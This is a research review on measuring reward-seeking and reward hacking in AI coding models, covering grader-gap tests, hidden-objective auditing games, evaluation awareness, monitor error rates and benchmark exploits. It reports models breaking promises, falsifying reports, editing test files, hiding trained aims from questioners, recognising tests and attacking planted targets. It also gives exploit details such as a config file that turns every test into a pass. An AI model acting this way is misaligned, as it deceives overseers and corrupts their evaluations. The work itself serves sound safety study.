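Their first version, which taught a model about one authority at a time, failed. They had trained several models to please a known authority, but each model's behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model whose only goal was to help users could similarly infer that users probably like whatever the grader rewards.

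The improved version makes the authorities disagree. It uses choices with no right answer, such as whether to build a list in the Python programming language with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. The researchers train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops. They train a second copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round. They then give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions. If $f$ is the use of comprehensions and $\neg f$ the use of loops, the grader gap is

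$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader $G$ prefers them and the developer $D$ prefers loops, and the other term is the rate when the preferences are reversed.

If the first copy used comprehensions in 60 percent of its answers and the second in 40 percent, the gap would be 20 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be 100 points for a model that always followed the grader and −100 for one that always followed the developer. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may give the grader and the developer equal weight, ignore both, or fail to recall the documents while it writes code.

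A difference in percentage points can make a change look small when the behavior is already very common or very rare. For most of their results, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate $R$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. A rise from 98 to 99.5 percent is only 1.5 points, but it multiplies the odds by about four, as does a rise from 50 to 80 percent.

The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each authority's preference, such as news articles, company style guides and meeting transcripts, so each copy of the model trained on about 9,200. They matched the two sets for length, tone and variety. The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, because the trained model might imitate such examples. Imitation would be a concern with the documents Hu and colleagues used, which described Claude as a model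 that hacks its rewards.

Besides the use of comprehensions, the researchers tested the choice between single and double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. They set the grader against three other authorities: the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law on coding style. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to consider it when writing code.

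### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover all the pairs of authorities, styles and opposing beliefs.

On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones did, whichever other authority the documents set against it. Earlier and later checkpoints differed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the later ones had not just become better at following whatever the documents said. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on tasks that mixed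 coding with a moral dilemma.

Coding style matters little in itself, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its coding work without it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while another copy learned the same thing with the two swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

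| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs and has a margin of error of at most about 6 points, so the difference between the checkpoints is too large to be due to chance. A second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

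The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the 87 percent rate afterward does not mean that they made it less honest. Documents in which the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate to 9 percent. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets drew attention to honesty and so made the models more honest in general. Because the documents moved the baseline, only the difference between the two copies is informative. The late checkpoint may already have learned to expect graders to reward completion.

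Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. These results do not quite contradict Turner, because a model that breaks its promise gets both the reward and the finished task. Højmark and colleagues published a transcript that fits the definition better. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it cannot show how reliably the model behaves this way.

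The test also cannot distinguish a schemer in Carlsmith's sense from a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake, since both would behave differently if their beliefs about the grader changed.

### Checks on models with known aims

Nobody knows what o3 was aiming for, so the researchers checked their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. For example, when the user and the grader wanted opposite things, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

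The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new role least well. It did lean further towards users than the original model. This suggests that comparing the gap across two versions of a model is more trustworthy than relying on the size of the gap in one version. If the documents about one authority happen to be more persuasive, that affects every version and mostly cancels out in a comparison.

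A further check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained by RLVR on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the test files. For the use of comprehensions on short Python problems, the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the three other authorities, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to hack. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately got the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack faster and did so more openly.

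A habit of editing test files would not by itself make a model write comprehensions, so the larger gaps suggest that the two models had also become more responsive to graders in general. But this check is less direct than the one with the three trained authorities, because a model can learn to hack without becoming reward-seeking, and nobody knew in advance how reward-seeking Redwood's models were.

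The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking in a company's own training still comes from a single run. Safety training might have reduced the effect or only changed where it appears. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b shows that a released model can also tend to follow the grader over its developers, at least on trivial style questions. Most of the tasks were short, and a model may resolve a conflict over quotation marks differently from one over a company's security.

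A result of zero would be hard to trust in a new model. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and even then the models often failed to recall the documents in more complicated tasks. Finetuning may also change the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the intended belief. More capable models might notice the implanted belief and hide the preferences the test is meant to reveal.

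### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The contrastive test works only if researchers already suspect that a model cares about its grader. An auditor of a new model would have to discover that first. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether auditors could make such a discovery.

The researchers began by giving a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim. They used invented documents to teach it that the reward models used in RLHF have 52 odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to Python code that breaks the usual naming rules. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. It came to exploit the other five as well, so it had learned more than a list of rewarded habits. It also adopted new biases described in an article in its prompt, more often when the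 article attributed them to reward models than when it attributed them to people such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Finally, the researchers trained it to hide its aim when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to its weights and samples of its training data, as a developer's own auditors would. The fourth, a team of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send it prompts.

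| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Internal features and replies that the team began for the model | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Replies that the team began for the model, and searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | No discovery | Over 70 |

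The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activations into features people can often interpret. An auditor can look up which training texts activate a feature most strongly. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviour and inspected the features it activated. One feature led the researcher to the invented documents about reward models. Team 3 instead wrote the opening words of the model's replies and let it continue, which sometimes made it mention reward models or the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered the biases.

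All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01 percent of the pretraining sample, or roughly 450 of 4.5 million texts. After finding one, they could search for the rest or ask the model about the Oxford study. Team 4 noticed many of the model's strange habits but identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours and never found their cause. Without the data, it could not rule out that someone had trained the model to have each habit separately.

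This is encouraging for auditors inside a company, but the experiment was easier than a real audit because documents spelled out the model's aim. No such documents would exist for a model that became reward-seeking by trial and error. The researchers also made the task harder than it might be in practice by training the model not to reveal its aim.

Team 1's success is also weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it first appears. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which did not use the audited model, and one of the invented documents was the 20th result. The autoencoders did find relevant features in some cases where the search failed, such as when the starting point was a recipe with misplaced chocolate instead of a description of the problem. The hours in the table cannot show which technique is best, because there were only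 four teams and they differed in size and background.

A later replication suggests that questioning a model can become even less useful. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave the open model Llama 3.3 70B the same hidden aim and released the resulting model for others to study. It too exploited biases that the researchers had left out of the second stage of training. Before they trained it to resist questioning, an automated interrogator often got it to admit its aim. Afterwards, the model almost never admitted it, even when the interrogator had been told the aim.

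Two techniques that had worked on Anthropic's model also failed. In the original study, asking the model to continue a description of an assistant with strange habits had revealed information about the biases in 11.4 percent of attempts, and letting it write the user's side of a conversation had done so in 1.2 percent. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero.

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with the model's internal activations. They used an autoencoder that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had already trained on the original Llama, so an auditor would not need to train a new one. One of its features became active when the model exploited various biases, such as by recommending films or giving countries' populations for no reason. The feature also responded to the invented documents, but it responded to chemistry and other technical subjects too. No blind teams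 took part this time, so nobody knows whether auditors would have recognised what the feature meant.

### GPT-6 Astra and tests that a model may recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It makes good results ambiguous, because a reward-seeking model would behave well whenever it thought a grader was looking for good behaviour. This ambiguity became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

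OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements. The first three rows of this table give results at the highest reasoning effort, and the last row covers 54,218 tasks that OpenAI recreated from its employees' use of the coding agent Codex.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
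| Attacking a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour in recreated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model cannot have learned those particular tests. The third test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and put an easier route to an answer in a system they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on planted targets like these, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. In the last row, the difference between 73 and 34 flagged tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

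OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, presented Astra as better aligned without mentioning evaluation awareness. Six days later, OpenAI revised the system card to add that a test with no observed failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results together with the remaining failures, Astra's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring. The company also removed a chart about reasoning on grading and oversight, saying the chart had caused confusion.

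In the recreated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Apollo Research tested a nearly final version for three days in its own scenarios, where Astra recognised the test in 41.1 percent of runs at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the highest. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates like this were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

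Critics suggest that Astra may behave well because it recognises tests. They point out that it reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of its runs on the task with the planted target. They also note that it improved most on tests that resembled the Hugging Face break-in, which could mean that OpenAI corrected particular failures without changing the model's underlying aims.

Astra's stated recognition of tests cannot explain all of its improvement on the planted target. If Astra never attacked when it recognised a test, but otherwise attacked as often as Sol (55.4 percent of the time), it would still have attacked in about 28 percent of runs if it recognised half of the tests. To reach zero, it would have had to recognise every test, including those where it wrote nothing about grading. OpenAI adds that most of Astra's stated reasoning about tests concerned whether the hacking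 problem was deliberately impossible, not the planted target. Sol reasoned about the planted target and still attacked it in more than half of its runs, so awareness does not guarantee good behaviour.

The recreated coding work supports the same conclusion. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer overall. The difference should have shrunk if the improvement came from the cases where Astra said it was being tested. The simulated office work also weakens the critics' second argument, because Astra's rate of harm was less than a fifth of Sol's on tasks that had little to do with hacking. The improvement was smaller when the models had their default instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, with rates of 8.0 percent for Sol and 3.0 percent for Astra.

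The critics' explanation therefore requires Astra to have recognised the situation without writing that down. That is possible, and transcripts alone cannot show whether it happened. Anthropic found that most grader awareness in its own models never appeared in their reasoning, and OpenAI says Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew the environment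 was simulated, the exercises would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real project. But AISI notes that models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before taking unauthorised actions against them.

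## Designing an evaluation that separates benign from exploitative change

Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant on many tasks like the date function in the first section, and its pass rate rises from 25 to nearly 100 percent. To find out how much of that rise would benefit users, the developer can score checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with both the training verifier and an independent one, and test them on fresh tasks, impossible tasks, and tasks where the developer has changed the assistant's beliefs about its grader. Both checkpoints need the same instructions, tools and time limits, because a difference in any of these could also change the scores.

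### The five comparisons

The training verifier runs the visible tests, which for the date task are four pairs of dates. It only confirms that the reward went up.

The independent verifier scores the same tasks using information that the training reward left out. It runs the assistant's code on a machine the assistant cannot reach, against the original tests and many other dates. This exposes a lookup list, as well as an edited test file if the code is wrong. A reviewer also reads the record of each run to catch tampering when the code is correct. The developer should score each answer twice, once counting only code in the requested block and once counting code anywhere in the answer. If only the stricter score rises, the assistant has learned the format.

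In the first section's example, the starting policy wrote honest solutions and lookup lists equally often, and training favoured both equally. The two verifiers would give these results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the visible tests | 25% | 100% |
| Correct on other dates too | 12.5% | 50% |
| Passes the visible tests but is wrong | 12.5% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of passing answers | 50% | 50% |

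Correct answers become four times as common, but half of the 75-point gain comes from lookup lists. A developer could report a pure improvement by publishing only the second row, or no change by publishing only the last row.

Roth and colleagues also report cheating and honest success separately, using a hack rate and a hack-free win rate, which is the share of games a model wins among those in which it did not hack. On average, o3 hacked about twice as often as GPT-5.4 (16.0 percent against 8.5) but had a higher hack-free win rate (56.0 percent against 52.3). The hack-free win rate overstates the ability of models that cheat mainly when a game is hard, because the games they play honestly are the easier ones.

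Fresh tasks show whether an improvement carries over to problems the assistant cannot have memorised. The developer should write them after collecting the training data, keep them private and score them with the independent verifier. Some should be close variations on old tasks, such as counting working days instead of calendar days, so that a lower score doesn't just mean the new tasks are harder.

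An impossible task is one the assistant can pass only by cheating. Its instructions should say that the written description takes priority over the tests, and should give the assistant a way to report a faulty test. *Background*, part of a 2025 series by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that some leading models cheated on most of the impossible tasks in one earlier study. The developer should pair each impossible task with a solvable version to see whether the assistant also cheats when it could succeed honestly. A sealed test environment is essential, because a model tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems after the institute accidentally gave it an impossible task.

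For the last comparison, the developer measures each checkpoint's grader gap using invented documents in which the grader and the developer disagree. They disagree about something like coding style, because documents in which the developer asks for lookup lists would be hard to believe.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) gives a reason to vary what a model believes the grader rewards, as well as whether it believes it is being tested. Telling agents that they were being evaluated had no significant effect on their performance in safety tests. Telling them what the evaluation was testing had a large effect, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect objectives. A helpful assistant would also adapt to a stated objective, so this sensitivity is not evidence of reward-seeking by itself. An evaluation can distinguish the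 two by making what the grader rewards conflict with what the developer wants, then checking which the assistant follows.

All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The developer should therefore include tasks recreated from ordinary work, or the evaluation could make the assistant look worse than it is.

### The pattern to expect from each kind of change

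The table separates real improvement from the harmless new habit of putting code in the requested block. Both are benign, but only real improvement makes the assistant better at programming. An asterisk marks results that remain ambiguous.

| Comparison, before and after training | Real improvement | Harmless habit | Exploitation | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training verifier | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises* |
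| Independent verifier, code in the block | Rises | Rises | Level or falls | Rises if the assistant expects strict grading* |
| Independent verifier, code anywhere | Rises | Level | Level or falls | Rises if the assistant expects strict grading* |
| Fresh tasks, code anywhere | Rises | Level | Level or falls | Rises if the assistant expects strict grading* |
| Passes on impossible tasks | Near zero | Near zero | Rise | Near zero or high, depending on what the assistant expects* |
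| Grader gap | No change | No change | May grow* | Grows |

A reward-seeking assistant that expects strict grading gets the same results as an honest one in every row but the last, and even there, a gap that stays at zero doesn't distinguish the two. A gap that grows between checkpoints is more informative, provided that the developer used the same documents for both.

The exploitation column in the same row is uncertain because an assistant can write lookup lists out of habit, which would leave its gap unchanged. But the gap did grow in Redwood Research's two test-editing models, so a developer who finds both more cheating and a larger gap still can't tell whether reward-seeking caused the cheating.

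If the independent score rises on old tasks but not on fresh ones, the assistant may have memorised answers, or the fresh tasks may be too hard. If the score falls on both, the assistant may be exploiting the training tests, or the hidden tests may be rejecting correct code. In the second case, reading a sample of the failed answers usually shows which explanation is right.

Most real runs will mix the columns, as the date example does, so the developer should estimate how much of the gain belongs to each column instead of choosing one label for the whole run.

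To show that the training verifier caused a change, the developer needs to repeat the run from the same starting checkpoint with a stricter verifier, as Helff and colleagues did on the train puzzles. The stricter verifier's hidden tests must differ from those used for the final scoring, or the final tests are no longer independent of training. Placebo rewards and pass@k can then help distinguish new skill from habits and abilities the assistant already had.

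### Two calculations about rare cheating

Nobody can read every run, so the developer will probably use a language model as a monitor. Suppose that 1 percent of runs contain cheating, and that the monitor catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.0090}{0.0288} \approx 31\%$$

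In 10,000 runs, the monitor would raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Most of the alarms are false because there are 99 times as many honest runs as dishonest ones. At a cheating rate of 10 percent, 83 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

A person can read the 288 flagged runs and remove the false alarms, but the ten missed cheats are among 9,712 unflagged runs. A random check of 100 unflagged runs would find at least one of the missed cheats only about 10 percent of the time. It is more efficient to mix known examples of cheating into the runs and count how many the monitor catches.

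False alarms also distort the comparison between checkpoints. If cheating triples from 1 to 3 percent, the share of flagged runs rises from 2.88 to 4.64 percent, which looks like an increase of only about 60 percent. The developer can correct for this if the monitor's error rates are known. If $a$ is the share of runs flagged, $s$ the share of cheating runs the monitor catches and $f$ the share of honest runs it wrongly flags, the true cheating rate is

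$$\frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

For the later checkpoint, this gives (0.0464 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 3 percent.

The correction fails if training changes how the assistant cheats. Suppose cheating triples but becomes subtler, so the monitor catches only 30 percent of it. The share of flagged runs then falls from 2.88 to 2.84 percent. The developer should therefore measure the catch rate for each checkpoint, using cheats that people have confirmed in that checkpoint's runs.

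The second calculation applies when a test finds no cheating. If the true cheating rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for $r$ gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about $3/n$.

| Runs without any cheating | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 475 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 0.6 percent, an assistant that handles a million tasks a day would cheat on 6,000 of them. The bound is too low if the monitor misses cheats or the runs are not independent. If the monitor catches 90 percent of cheats, the bound for 125 runs rises from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. If those 125 runs are 25 scenarios repeated five times, and the assistant always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they count as only 25 runs and the bound is 12 percent.

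A developer would need about 2,300 independent runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 1 to 2 percent. Tests with impossible tasks or planted exploits need fewer runs because they make cheating more common, but the cheating rates on these tests don't carry over to ordinary work.

### Testing the tests

The independent verifier and the impossible tasks can also have faults. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, found some in its own evaluations when it searched old logs for cheating. In their introduction to the results, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. This definition depends on the evaluator's intent, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or knowing that it did anything wrong.

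CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which a model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. It found the highest rate of successful cheating on its version of CVE-Bench, where models have to attack a server through a specified software vulnerability. In at least 4.8 percent of the logs, a model succeeded by some other means, such as sending the server endless random data until it stopped responding. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess the secret string in a hacking challenge, and none succeeded. A developer who wants to know how a model tends to behave should therefore count attempts as well as successes.

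CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes using reviewer models to search the logs. The models read each log and were given a list of known cheats, examples of what did and did not count, and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average was at least 5 and a person had confirmed that the cheat succeeded.

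CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, since people can remove false alarms but will never see a case that the reviewers missed. It also recommends hidden tests, scoring files that the model can't edit, and clear rules. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench forbade models from looking up any additional information, although human researchers would normally read the target's source code. The new rules allow this but still forbid looking up ready-made attacks. Clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms. CAISI now runs coding evaluations entirely offline. It calls its advice preliminary, and many of its examples come from models that were old by late 2026.

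Even careful human review can leave many faulty tests in place. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three experts reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that were not part of the described task.

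That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. Even if the other problems are all sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so there was little room left to measure progress.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem description left out. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the wording of some problems. When evaluating the coding assistant, strict tests like these could hide a real improvement, and memorised fixes could be mistaken for one.

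Because OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, its audit was good at finding tests that reject correct work but poor at finding tests that accept wrong work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for tests that accept wrong work. Its system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's scoring code, list its flaws and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

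BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. On SWE-bench Verified, it put nine lines of code in a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically, and they changed every test result to a pass. This worked because the benchmark restores its known test files before scoring but does not remove new files that the agent has created. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, was just as easy to exploit.

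These results show what a determined attacker could do, not how often models cheat. CAISI found successful cheating in only a few of every thousand logs from SWE-bench Verified. For the coding assistant, an audit like BenchJack's shows which exploits the developer should look for, and the assistant's own runs show whether it uses them. (The BenchJack paper says that OpenAI's audit found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI mainly found the opposite.)

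### What developers do before release

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of monitoring: probes of the model's internal activations, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

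Adding a second layer of review reduces false alarms. Suppose a second reviewer checks the 288 alarms from the earlier calculation and confirms 90 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the false ones. About 80 percent of the confirmed alarms are then correct, up from 31 percent, but the two reviewers together catch only 81 percent of the cheating. The benefit is smaller if both reviewers make the same mistakes.

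OpenAI tests these monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. It also uses red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. In September of that year, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Comparing checkpoints would be most useful before a run continues, when the developer can still correct a verifier and repeat part of the training. Monitoring can show that a model misbehaves, but the developer needs to compare it with an earlier checkpoint to see whether training made the misbehaviour more common.

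Anthropic also reviews models before its staff use them. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects all of its models' behaviour. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In those cases, an assistant would pass every comparison except the one that changes its beliefs.

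In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

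Outside assessors are starting to get more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project inside the company to find out how well its evaluations of trained models capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month, six-person project that examines, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight. Assessors inside a company could compare training checkpoints instead of seeing only the finished model, as outside testers usually do.

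### Repairing training environments first

Developers have good reason to work on the training environments before running any of these tests. If the developer moves the test file to a machine that the assistant can't reach, editing tests never earns a reward, so training never reinforces it. An evaluation can find the habit only after the assistant has learned it, when it may be difficult to remove. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied ordinary safety training to a model that had learned to cheat, and the model's behaviour improved in chats but not in agentic work.

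Most of the flaws that BenchJack found affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A developer can therefore remove much of the opportunity for exploitation by fixing the benchmark-wide flaws, since each repair protects every task.

Developers should also fix tests that reject correct work. If a faulty test rejects honest solutions, only cheating earns a reward. Training on tests with faults like those in SWE-bench Verified could therefore teach an assistant to cheat.

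But repairs often leave other loopholes. When Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent patch the ten benchmarks, the original exploits mostly stopped working. BenchJack then searched again and found new ones. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10 percent, and to zero on two. The other benchmarks had deeper problems that a patch could not fix, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same process. Claude Code did both the attacking and the patching, so a result of zero means only that Claude Code found no more exploits.

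An assistant can also learn about cheating outside the repaired environments, for example from its pretraining data, and even a perfect grader would not prevent reward-seeking. A low cheating rate in repaired environments may just mean that the assistant had little opportunity to cheat. The developer should therefore keep some environments with known loopholes for evaluation only. If their results became part of the reward, the assistant could learn to recognise and avoid these loopholes without becoming more honest elsewhere.
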